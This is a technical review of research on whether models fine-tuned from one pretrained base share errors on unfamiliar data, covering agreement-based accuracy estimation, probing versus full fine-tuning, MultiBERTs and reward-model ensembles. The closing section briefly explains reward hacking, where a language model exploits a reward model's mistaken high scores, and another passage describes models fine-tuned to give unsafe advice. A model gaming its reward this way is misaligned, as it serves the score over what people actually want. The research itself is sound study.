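Saxena and colleagues say in the main text that they fully fine-tuned their language models for up to 20 epochs at learning rates of at most 1 × 10⁻⁶. The SQuAD settings in the appendix mostly match this. The random-head and data-order runs used 2 × 10⁻⁷ for GPT2-Medium and BERT and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for OPT-125M, but some data-subset runs exceeded the limit. With a tenth of the data, OPT-125M trained at ten times its usual rate, which roughly makes up for having a tenth as many updates per epoch.

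For MNLI, however, the appendix lists rates of 0.0005 for GPT2-Medium and 0.001 for OPT-125M, and ten times those rates for the data-subset runs. These rates are 500 to 10,000 times the limit in the main text.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. SQuAD has about 88,000 training questions, so 20 epochs in batches of 32 take about 55,000 updates. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each update. At OPT-125M's learning rate for SQuAD, no weight could therefore move more than about 0.02 in the whole run. At its learning rate for MNLI, a weight could move that far in 22 updates, less than 1% of the first epoch.

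If the appendix is right, the MNLI models weren't lightly fine-tuned, and the full fine-tuning results on SNLI are weak evidence about models that stay close to their base. The modest gap between the ensembles on SNLI (11.70% against about 15.5%) would then fit the pattern Saxena and colleagues describe, in which the source of randomness matters less as the weights move further. The listed learning rates may instead belong to the linear probes on the same data, since rates of that size are ordinary when only a head is trained. The SQuAD and CLIP results don't depend on which explanation is correct.

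### Shifts with no line

Random heads can't produce a linear trend in agreement when accuracy doesn't follow one. On Camelyon17 (tumour images from a new hospital), a linear fit explained only 59% of the variation in agreement between random-head probes, compared with 85% on iWildCam (wildlife photographs from new camera locations).

Saxena and colleagues left these datasets and ten of the corruptions out of their main comparison with other estimation methods. One of the two versions of ALine was the most accurate method on 13 of the 16 remaining shifts. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), a competing method, beat both versions of ALine on ten of the 12 excluded shifts. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID inputs above it equals the model's ID accuracy, then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD inputs above that threshold.

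Estimates can be close even when the line fits poorly. ALine-S had a percentage error of 6.44% on Camelyon17, where the line was by far the weakest, and 71.84% on ImageNet photographs with glass blur, where the line explained 87% of the variation. Camelyon17 has only two classes, so even a model that guesses is right about half the time, which leaves less room for large percentage errors.

Agreement also followed no clear line when the models were not fine-tuned. Saxena and colleagues took versions of OLMo-7B, an openly released language model, saved at different points in its pretraining, and had them answer questions. F1 followed no clear line either.

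### Adding more base models

A developer could also get variety by fine-tuning several base models. Saxena and colleagues expected that two models from different bases might instead agree too little, or that their agreement might depend on how much pretraining data they shared. They fine-tuned 11 language models of up to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, versions of GPT2 and OPT, Llama 2, and two of Llama 2's descendants, Alpaca and Vicuna.

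Accuracy and agreement each followed a line, and the two lines matched, even when the pairs mixed different bases. With multiple bases, ALine-D's percentage error was 3.61% on both Amazon and Reddit passages and 2.90% on SNLI. For random-head ensembles from a single base, it was 6.34% on Amazon, 3.48% on Reddit and 11.70% on SNLI. The error was much lower with multiple bases on SNLI but no lower on Reddit. The multi-base ensembles also had random heads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bases.

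If pairs from one base and pairs from different bases fall on the same line, two pairs with equal ID agreement also have about equal OOD agreement, whether or not each pair shares a base. Pairs from different bases may still agree less on both kinds of data, but the line alone doesn't show whether they do. Saxena and colleagues suspect that their language models were pretrained on fairly similar text, since vision models pretrained on different data tend to follow different accuracy lines.

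### What the study leaves unmeasured

Saxena and colleagues aimed to estimate accuracy, so they report how well ALine does this, not how often two models are wrong together. They had the labels to calculate joint failure rates and error correlations. Publishing these statistics for each ensemble would show directly how many mistakes random heads remove.

Their experiments also don't test reversion, because they never compare a fine-tuned CLIP model's predictions with zero-shot CLIP's. Models in a data-order ensemble could make the same mistakes because they all kept the predictions of the head they started from, or because they all learned the same thing from the same data. The results for data subsets are some evidence against the second explanation, because those models were trained on largely different images and still agreed too much. But random samples from one dataset share its general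 patterns, so these results don't rule it out.

The experiments also don't measure how far apart the models' weights are. Random heads clearly put the models further apart at the start, but they also give the models different initial predictions. The success of random heads therefore shows that a shared base doesn't force near-identical OOD predictions, but not that distance between the weights is what makes the predictions differ.

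Most of the single-base results come from models that are small and old by current standards. GPT2 dates from 2019, and even the Llama models in the multi-base experiment are from 2023.

### ODP-Bench

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested agreement-based estimation much more widely, though for a different purpose. They compared ten methods of predicting OOD performance without labels, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. They scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order of OOD accuracy and −1 if it reverses the order. They called a method effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7.

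By that standard, agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, the most of any method, followed by ATC with 19. Agreement scored 0.991 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.996 on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's. It scored 0.508 on iWildCam and −0.637 on Camelyon17, where it ranked worse models above better ones.

Agreement also did badly on three datasets built around misleading cues. In Waterbirds, most of the waterbirds in the training images appear against water, while those in the test images appear against land. Agreement scored 0.473 on Waterbirds, 0.162 on a dataset of faces and −0.530 on one of chest X-rays. All ten methods did badly on these datasets, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the models were confidently following the misleading cue. Agreement is unreliable in that situation because if every model learns that water means waterbird, they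 will all make the same mistake and agree with one another.

These scores aren't evidence for or against what Saxena and colleagues found about single-base ensembles, because most of the benchmark's model collections mix many architectures. The ImageNet collection, for example, contains 109 separately released models. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the OOD estimates are too high, which is the failure that matters here. ALine-S uses one line to turn every model's ID accuracy into an OOD estimate. If that line is too close to the diagonal, every estimate may be far too high, but models with higher ID accuracy still get higher estimates, so the ranking doesn't change. On an ensemble of near-identical models, ALine-S could get a perfect rank correlation while overestimating every model's accuracy by 20 points.

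One of Yu and colleagues' comparisons comes closer to the single-base question. For PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they trained two architectures from three kinds of pretraining, with five random seeds for each combination. Agreement worked best for models pretrained on labelled images, while ATC and two other methods worked best for models pretrained like CLIP. That would fit the idea that fine-tuned CLIP models agree too much, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this explanation and offer a different one. Most methods also did worse with the larger architecture, so success with small models may not carry over to large ones.

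### Larger language models

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, a newer paper that shares an author with the agreement study, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) used larger models. They fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that showed a bad habit, such as giving unsafe medical advice. They then measured how often each model showed the same habit on other subjects, such as cooking or do-it-yourself repairs. They did not measure agreement.

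After a probit transform, the rate on the new subject was linearly related to the rate on the training subject. When fine-tuning changed all the layers, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation for each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main results. For the pair of medical advice and do-it-yourself repairs, it explained 97%.

The lines sloped upwards, which is evidence against complete reversion. If the fine-tuned models had gone back to the base model's behaviour on new subjects, their rate of unsafe answers there would have stayed the same however unsafe they became on medical questions, and the lines would have been flat. For models trained on advice about extreme sports and tested on medical questions, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four, so OLMo kept more of its original behaviour on the new subject.

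The slope also depended on which layers the fine-tuning changed. For medical advice and do-it-yourself repairs, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Changing the weight decay strength or the LoRA rank affected the slope much less.

These rates don't show whether two models fail on the same questions. Repeating the agreement test on models of this size would require training ensembles whose members differ only in data order, data subset or the starting values of the LoRA matrices, then comparing the members' answers question by question.

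## Linear probing compared with full fine-tuning

Two linear probes on the same base model share all of its encoder weights, while full fine-tuning can change those weights differently in each model. If shared weights cause shared mistakes, two probes should fail together more often than two fully fine-tuned models. The experiments partly support this, but full fine-tuning often causes more mistakes on out-of-distribution data, so two fully fine-tuned models can fail together more often than two probes even when their errors are less similar.

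### Do models that keep more of the base fail together more?

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested their component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from shared parts will fail the same people more often. They ranked four training methods by how much of the base model each preserves, from most to least: probing, BitFit (which trains only the bias terms), full fine-tuning and training from scratch. They predicted that the homogenization ratio (observed joint failures divided by expected joint failures) would fall in that order.

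Their image experiments used CLIP and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. One model had to detect earrings and another necklaces. They trained both by probing, by full fine-tuning, or from random weights with the same architecture, for ten epochs each and with five random seeds. They had also planned to include eyeglasses and neckties, but the models made so few errors on those that nobody was misclassified on all four tasks.

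The language experiments compared probing, BitFit and full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT, again with five seeds. They used four collections of text: film reviews, news articles, text from Yahoo, and forum posts that might contain hate speech.

Linear probing was more homogeneous than full fine-tuning in both settings, as predicted. But on the photographs, the models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous. On the texts, the BitFit models were about as homogeneous as the fully fine-tuned ones, although BitFit left 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged.

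Bommasani, Creel and colleagues suspect that the training data explain the result for models trained from scratch. Those image models were trained only on CelebA, so they may have learned quirks of the dataset that the others, also trained on CelebA, avoided because of CLIP's much broader pretraining. For example, if most people wearing jewellery in the photographs had long hair, the models trained from scratch might rely on long hair and miss the earrings and necklace of someone with short hair.

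Their experiments on loan, census and law-school records give this some support. Models for different tasks generally failed the same people more often when trained on the same records than when trained on separate samples, even when error rates were nearly identical. The difference tended to shrink as the samples grew.

The BitFit result suggests that the number of unchanged weights is a poor measure of how much two models share. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x + b) outputs 0 for inputs between −1 and 1 when b is −1. If training moves b to 1, the output for those inputs becomes positive, although the weight on x hasn't changed. BitFit can make such changes in every layer, so the features can change a lot. Saxena and colleagues' agreement results for GPT2 were also the same for BitFit as for full fine-tuning.

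We can learn little about individual inputs from the language result. The four collections contain different texts, so Bommasani, Creel and colleagues couldn't count how often all the models failed on the same one. Instead, they sorted the texts into three groups (more male words, more female words, and the rest) and checked whether the models did badly on the same groups in every task. This version of the ratio uses only each model's error rate in each group. It rises above 1 if the same group is harder for every model, as the severely corrupted images were in the earlier example. If each model had the same error rate in every group, the ratio would be 1, regardless of which texts the models got wrong.

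The image result concerns individuals. Accuracy probably doesn't explain why probing had the higher ratio, because probes usually make more errors than fine-tuned models on familiar data, which lowers the highest ratio they can reach. But the two models were doing different tasks, and the experiment had no pairs with different pretrained bases, so it compares sharing a pretrained base with having no pretrained base. The test photographs also appear to be ordinary held-out ones from CelebA, so the result may not apply to out-of-distribution data.

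### How full fine-tuning can damage good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al.) explains why changing the encoder can make a model worse on OOD data. The problem appears even in a network with three weights.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and the correct score is x₁ + x₂. The encoder computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the feature already equals the correct score. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0.

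Linear probing changes only v. Training brings v to 1, which gives the correct score for every input, including those with a nonzero x₂.

Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together. It never changes b₂, because b₂ has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0. Many pairs of v and b₁ fit the fine-tuning data, since only their product has to equal 1. When the training steps are very small, v² − b₁² stays constant, so the initial head determines which pair the model reaches. If v starts at 0 (run A), training ends with v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. If v starts at 2 (run B), it ends with v = 1.82 and b₁ = 0.55.

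| Input | Correct score | Linear probe | Fine-tuned, run A | Fine-tuned, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), unfamiliar | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.82 |
| (1, −0.9), unfamiliar | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.64 |
| (−0.9, 1), unfamiliar | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.92 |

The encoder still gives the input (0, 1) its pretrained feature value of 1. But fine-tuning changed the features of familiar inputs, and the head adapted to those changed features, so the score for (0, 1) is wrong. A fine-tuned model can therefore keep the base model's features on an unfamiliar input and still give a worse answer than a linear probe that uses the same features.

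If a positive score means "ship" and all four inputs are ships, run B gets the third input wrong and run A gets the fourth wrong. Full fine-tuning has added errors that the probe doesn't make, but on a different input in each run.

Kumar and colleagues prove a more general result for two-layer linear networks whose fine-tuning data leave some directions of the input unused. If the head starts from random values or zeros and the pretrained features are good enough, the fully fine-tuned model's OOD error stays above a positive bound throughout training, even with infinitesimal steps. The bound increases with the mismatch between the initial head v₀ and the best head v*, measured as |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|. As the pretrained features get closer to perfect, the linear probe's OOD loss becomes negligible compared with the fine-tuned model's. On ID data, full fine-tuning does better whenever the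 features are imperfect, because it can correct them.

They propose training a linear probe first, then fine-tuning the whole model starting from the probe's head. In the example, v and b₁ both start at 1 and the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change any parameters.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten distribution shifts. They used a CLIP model for ImageNet and, for the other datasets, ResNet-50 networks pretrained in several ways. They chose the training settings without using any OOD data. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent.

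| Fine-tuning data | OOD test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR-10.1, collected in much the same way | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR10 | STL, a different photograph collection | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Living-17 (animals) | Other species of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Entity-30 (broad categories) | Other members of the same categories | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| DomainNet, sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
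| Satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, collected in much the same way | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | Artistic renditions | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | Sketches | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | Photographs that a standard network misclassified | 27.8 | 45.7 |

Full fine-tuning averaged higher than probing on ID data (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower on OOD data (59.3% against 66.2%). Probing did worse only on the two OOD test sets that closely resemble the fine-tuning data. About a third of its total OOD advantage comes from DomainNet, where the training set is small and probing was also better on ID data.

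Probing first and then fine-tuning averaged 85.7% accuracy on ID data and 68.9% on OOD data, better than either method alone. It was less accurate than probing alone on Entity-30 (62.3% against 63.2%), but the difference is within the margin of error.

Stopping training early didn't close the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used OOD labels to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and probing 67.1%. But the order reversed with weaker pretrained features. When they repeated the Living-17 experiment with an older base model that was about ten percentage points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning beat probing on OOD data by 71% to 66%.

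They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on Living-17, and found an average distance of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. Probing first reduced both distances by a factor of nearly 20. The ID features moved further, as the theory implies, but only by about 13%. In the three-weight example, the feature for (0, 1) doesn't move at all, but here the features of polar bears apparently moved nearly as far as those of black bears. This is evidence against the idea that a fully fine-tuned encoder stays in its pretrained state on unfamiliar images from the same task. It is also unclear how much of the accuracy gap such a small difference in movement can explain.

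Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a similar trade-off in a larger CLIP model, using ImageNet and five shifted versions of it:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Linear probe | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |

Full fine-tuning started from CLIP's zero-shot head here, so a randomly initialised head can't be the only cause of the damage. But the zero-shot head was nearly nine points less accurate on ImageNet than the trained one, so it still had to change a lot, and the encoder could change with it.

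Even when every weight was trained, lighter fine-tuning with a lower learning rate kept more of the base model's OOD accuracy. With a smaller CLIP model, raising the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy on the shifted data by 8 points.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer work still treats this loss of OOD accuracy as a problem. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) observes that plain fine-tuning makes models like CLIP less robust, and describes existing remedies as ways of keeping the fine-tuned model close to the base. *FACT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning on a limited set of chosen examples, trains a randomly initialized head first and then the whole model.

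But preserving the base model's features helps only if those features suit the task. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tested encoders for tissue images before and after fine-tuning. Every encoder's overall rank improved, and eight of the ten most robust encoders were fine-tuned.

The researchers grouped the features of one encoder, Phikon-v2, into clusters and compared them with labels for the hospital that supplied each image and for whether the tissue contained metastatic cancer. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of about 0 means the match is no better than chance. Before fine-tuning, the clusters scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for cancer. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.67 for cancer. Linear probes on the original encoder could easily have learned to rely on differences between hospitals, and would then have tended to fail together on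 images from a new hospital.

These results compare encoders, so they don't show that full fine-tuning beats probing in general. They do fit Kumar and colleagues' condition that the pretrained features must be good. The survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) similarly warns that good linear-probe results on tidy benchmarks may overstate how robust the frozen features are.

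Simple probes can also be fragile on large language models. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to estimate the models' uncertainty. Most probe designs were about equally robust to distribution shift, but linear probes could be substantially less robust, depending on how the researchers trained them. Freezing the base model therefore doesn't guarantee good OOD performance.

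### More accurate, but more alike

The clearest evidence that probes make the same errors comes from Wortsman and colleagues, who wanted to measure how much two linear classifiers on CLIP differ. Two classifiers trained on the same ImageNet data had "negligible" diversity, so they trained the classifiers on different halves of the data instead. That similarity fits the earlier derivation, in which long training erases most of what each head started with. Saxena and colleagues' random-head probes, which were trained more lightly, agreed less.

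Even when models share the whole encoder, the source of the head affects their errors. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the scores of zero-shot CLIP and a linear probe on the same encoder. The combination had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the shifted data, compared with 73.4% for zero-shot CLIP alone and 72.6% for the probe alone. The two heads must therefore fail on partly different images.

Full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee variety among models either. In Saxena and colleagues' CLIP experiments, accuracy estimates based on agreement were worse after full fine-tuning than after probing for two of the three kinds of ensemble. Lower OOD accuracy could have contributed, so this result doesn't prove that the fine-tuned models shared more errors, but it counts against assuming they shared far fewer.

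Even if the fine-tuned models are more varied, they may still fail together more often. In the worst case for probing, two probes fail on exactly the same inputs, so their joint failure rate equals the error rate of either one. Two fully fine-tuned models then fail together less often only if

share of errors in common < probe's error rate / fine-tuned model's error rate

Kumar and colleagues' average OOD error rates were 33.8% for linear probing and 40.7% for full fine-tuning. At those rates, two fine-tuned models fail together more often than two identical probes if they share more than 83% of their errors (33.8/40.7). This threshold is 94% on Entity-30, where the methods are almost equally accurate, 62% on artistic renditions and 46% on DomainNet. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, fine-tuned models make fewer errors than probes, so even two identical fine-tuned models would fail together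 less often than two identical probes.

In Sadrtdinov and colleagues' experiments on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, models fully fine-tuned from the same base shared at least 69% of their errors, although they had different random heads. A pair with that much overlap might do better than two identical probes on Entity-30 but would do worse on DomainNet.

A developer can also combine a linear probe with a fully fine-tuned model. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, did this with models from the distortion study. They rescaled each model's scores until its average confidence matched its ID accuracy, then averaged the two models' probabilities. Without the rescaling, an overconfident model could dominate the average. Compared with the probe alone, OOD accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.3% on STL and from 63.2% to 64.7%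 on Entity-30, and stayed at 82.2% on Living-17.

The gain on STL gives a rough idea of how much the two models' errors differ. If the average is right only when at least one model is right, the fine-tuned model must be correct on at least about 15% of the images the probe gets wrong, so the two could still share up to about 85% of the probe's errors. These limits aren't strict, because averaging can occasionally produce the right answer from two different wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues report that mixed pairs also beat pairs of the same kind, but that comparison includes several other ways of making models robust.

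Probing first and then fine-tuning makes each model more accurate on OOD data, but it may also make the models more alike. The initial probes are likely to be very similar if they train on the same data for long enough, so fine-tuning would start from nearly the same head every time and then change the features very little. Even if all their errors were identical, two such models would both fail on only 31.1% of OOD inputs on average, compared with 33.8% for identical probes. Two fully fine-tuned models would have to share less than 76% of their errors to both fail on fewer than 31.1% of inputs.

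Penalties that keep a fine-tuned model close to its base involve a similar trade-off. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* proposes constraining what the model computes instead of its weights, and reports better ID and OOD accuracy across several CLIP models. Keeping outputs close to the base model's preserves its correct answers on unfamiliar inputs, but also makes every model fine-tuned this way more likely to keep the same wrong ones.

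## Changing the fine-tuning run or changing the pretraining run

A developer who wants models that fail on different inputs can fine-tune one base model several times or use several base models. Repeating the fine-tuning takes much less compute, but the models' failures may vary less. Researchers can measure this difference by changing only the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its data. They compare models fine-tuned from one base with different seeds to models whose pretraining seeds also differ. Each model in the second group has its own base, but the bases share an architecture and a source of pretraining data.

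### A hundred models from one BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random initial weights of the classification head and the order of the training data. Each run updated all the weights for three epochs.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI examples they had not trained on. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that separates models that understand sentence structure from models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. A model using it would wrongly conclude that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". A second shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies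 any unbroken run of its words, and a third is to assume that it implies any complete clause within it, even one introduced by "if".

HANS has 30 kinds of example, and the shortcuts give the right answer on half of them. A model only has to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives percent accuracy on the other half, where the shortcuts are wrong.

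| Kind of example | Lowest of 100 runs | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words: subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Same words: prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Same words: relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Same words: nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Same words: passive sentence | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Same words, all five kinds | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Unbroken run of words, all five kinds | 1 | 5 | 14 |
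| Complete clause, all five kinds | 3 | 13 | 24 |

A shared base clearly doesn't force models to behave alike on unfamiliar sentences. The models also don't seem to be reverting to pretrained behaviour, because BERT can't do this task until a classification head is added, and the fine-tuned models' errors match shortcuts they could have learned from MNLI. On examples where the shortcuts give the right answer, the models scored at least 93% in each of the three categories.

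McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit MNLI about equally well, so the head's random initial weights and the order of the training data determine which one a run reaches. MNLI contains few examples on which these settings give different answers.

### How accuracy can vary while errors overlap

These models differ widely in accuracy but still share many errors. On the examples with subject and object swapped, the worst run got every example wrong, so it made every error that the best run made. Two runs with the average accuracy of 19% must both be wrong on at least 62% of these examples, because even if they were right on entirely different examples, those would make up only 38% of the total.

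The same arithmetic gives a minimum for any pair:

joint failure rate ≥ 1 − accuracy of model 1 − accuracy of model 2

For two average runs, this minimum is 98% on passive sentences and 90% on the examples with an unbroken sequence of words. Most of the variation between runs is in the examples with the same words in a different order. Nearly every run did badly on the other two shortcuts.

Taking a majority vote across runs would not fix the low accuracy on the swapped examples. On average, 19 runs in 100 get a swapped example right, and a majority needs more than 50. Even if the correct votes were distributed as favourably as possible, the vote could be right on at most about 37% of the examples, whereas the best single run scored 66%.

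The MNLI results show the same mixture on familiar data. Of the 9,815 test examples, all 100 models got 6,526 right and 526 wrong. On the remaining 28%, whether a model was right depended on the run. If the models' errors had been independent, there would almost certainly be no example that all 100 got wrong. The 526 examples make up about a third of each model's errors.

Pairs of models overlap much more than that. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the MNLI examples. Their error rates were about 16%, so the formula for agreement implies that each model shared at least 78% of its errors with the other.

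Some of these shared errors have little to do with BERT. McCoy and colleagues found that some of the 526 examples arguably have the wrong label. Others require counting, or knowledge such as the length of a forearm. Because all 100 models came from one base, the experiment can't show how many of the shared errors came from that base, how many from MNLI, and how many from the difficulty of the examples.

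### Pretraining BERT again

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that their models would have varied even more if each had started from a separately pretrained BERT. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, made this testable by pretraining BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. They fine-tuned each of the 25 base models five times on each task and compared the predictions of every pair.

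| Test data | Agreement, same base | Agreement, different bases |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all examples | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, where the shortcuts are wrong | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Changing the base lowered agreement in every row. Sellam and colleagues emphasise that the gap is larger on unfamiliar data. The gap was 6.4 points on the hard half of HANS but averaged 1 to 2 points on the familiar data of GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI.

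However, the models tested on HANS had trained on MNLI, so MNLI is the fairer comparison. Changing the base raised disagreement from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI, a gap of 3.5 points, and from 11.7% to 18.1% on the hard half of HANS. Both are increases of about 55%. By this proportional measure, sharing a base limited the models' variety just as much on familiar sentences as on unfamiliar ones.

On both datasets, models that shared a base and differed only in their fine-tuning disagreed about 65% as often as models from different bases.

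We can also estimate how much sharing a base increases shared errors. If Sellam and colleagues scored HANS with two possible answers, as McCoy and colleagues did, two models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The rate at which both fail is then their average error rate minus half their disagreement rate. Every model appears in the same number of same-base pairs, and in the same number of different-base pairs, so the average error rate is the same for both kinds of pair. Disagreement was 6.4 points lower for pairs with a shared base, so their joint failure rate would be 3.2 points higher. If the average error rate was 85%, as in the 100 runs from a single BERT, two models would both fail on about 79% of these examples with a shared base and 76% with different bases, so most joint failures would remain after a change of base.

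The base matters more for some other behaviours. Sellam and colleagues also trained models to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely the models' choices followed gender stereotypes about occupations. The score averaged 0.45, and the averages for the 25 bases varied around it by about 0.11. They would have varied by only about 0.05 if the base had made no difference.

Five fine-tuning runs per base might still give a misleading average, so the researchers chose five of the bases and trained 25 models from each. Models from one base averaged 0.37 and those from another averaged 0.57, a statistically significant difference. A developer who fine-tuned only the second base, however many times, would have overestimated how biased this kind of model tends to be.

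### When only the order of the data changes

The 100 BERT models had different heads as well as different data orders, so either could explain why they varied. A vision experiment comes closer to isolating data order. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP models to judge whether two objects in an image were identical. They trained the models on one kind of object and tested them on others. The four kinds were random squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of real objects.

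The best model was a CLIP vision transformer trained on squiggles. The median of its five runs was 99.6% on new squiggles and between 96.7% and 99.1% on the three unfamiliar kinds of object, but one run did much worse on all three. Similarly, two of the five runs of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters did much worse than the rest.

Tartaglini and colleagues say that these runs differed only in how the training images were grouped into batches. This is true only if the new head started from the same weights each time. The frequency of bad runs is very uncertain because there were only five runs of each model.

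This seems to conflict with the CLIP agreement experiments, where shuffling the data left models too similar. One likely reason is that most of those models were linear probes, which move towards the same best-fitting head whatever the order of the data. Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so it can reach many different solutions.

The encoder had to change here for the models to succeed. When Tartaglini and colleagues froze the encoder, a vision transformer, and trained only a probe on squiggles, the best probe scored 82% on new squiggles but only 51% to 56% on the other objects, where chance is 50%. Reordering the training data probably would not have made such a probe generalise well.

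But updating the encoder doesn't guarantee variety. Fully fine-tuned CLIP models in the agreement experiments also agreed too much when only their data order differed. The task may also matter. Several rules might separate identical squiggles from different ones, and only some would work on photographs. For CIFAR10, there may be fewer rules that fit the training data but give different answers on blurred or noisy images.

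The amount of training may also matter, though the number of epochs is a poor guide to it. Tartaglini and colleagues trained for 70 epochs, but with 6,400 images in batches of 128, this was only 3,500 updates, the same number as in seven epochs on CIFAR10 in batches of 100. The BERT studies differ more clearly in their learning rates. Sellam and colleagues tried rates from 0.00002 to 0.00005 on the GLUE tasks, at least 100 times the rate that the agreement study used for BERT on question answering.

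The two findings are also compatible for a simpler reason. Five runs form ten pairs, and if four of the runs generalise well, six of the pairs contain two good models. Two models that are each 97% accurate agree on at least 94% of images. In most pairs, the two models would therefore look almost identical, and a developer who compared only two runs could easily miss the bad one.

### Reward models and the outputs they select

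A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to choose or train for better ones. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. If the reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, its predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A reward model soon has to score unfamiliar inputs, because the language model learns to write whatever scores highly and its answers move away from the ones that people compared. If the reward model wrongly gives some kind of answer a high score, training produces more answers of that kind. Researchers call this reward hacking.

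Combining several reward models should help if they make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the reward models need different pretrained bases for this. The researchers pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run used a different seed, which changed the initial weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each base five times on each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

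The three tasks were scoring summaries of Reddit posts, scoring an assistant's replies, and judging whether a summary of a news article was consistent with the article. On familiar data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

Eisenstein and colleagues then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and recorded which one each reward model scored highest. With two answers per prompt, this measures how often two reward models prefer different answers:

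| Task and size of reward model | Disagreement, same base | Disagreement, different bases | Same-base disagreement as a share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 9.6% | 18.9% | 51% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 11.4% | 22.0% | 52% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 14.1% | 21.9% | 64% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 11.5% | 19.5% | 59% |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 12.6% | 19.0% | 66% |
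| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 14.0% | 18.8% | 74% |

Repeating only the fine-tuning produced between half and three quarters as much disagreement between reward models as also changing the pretrained base. The share for BERT was 65%. For the reward models, the share rose with size on both tasks, mainly because larger models from the same base disagreed more with each other. Three sizes and five bases per size are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that a shared base makes larger reward models more alike.

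The reward models agree less often on the best answer when there are more to choose from. With 64 summaries per post, the largest models picked the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a base model and 26% if they didn't. Random choices would match less than 2% of the time.

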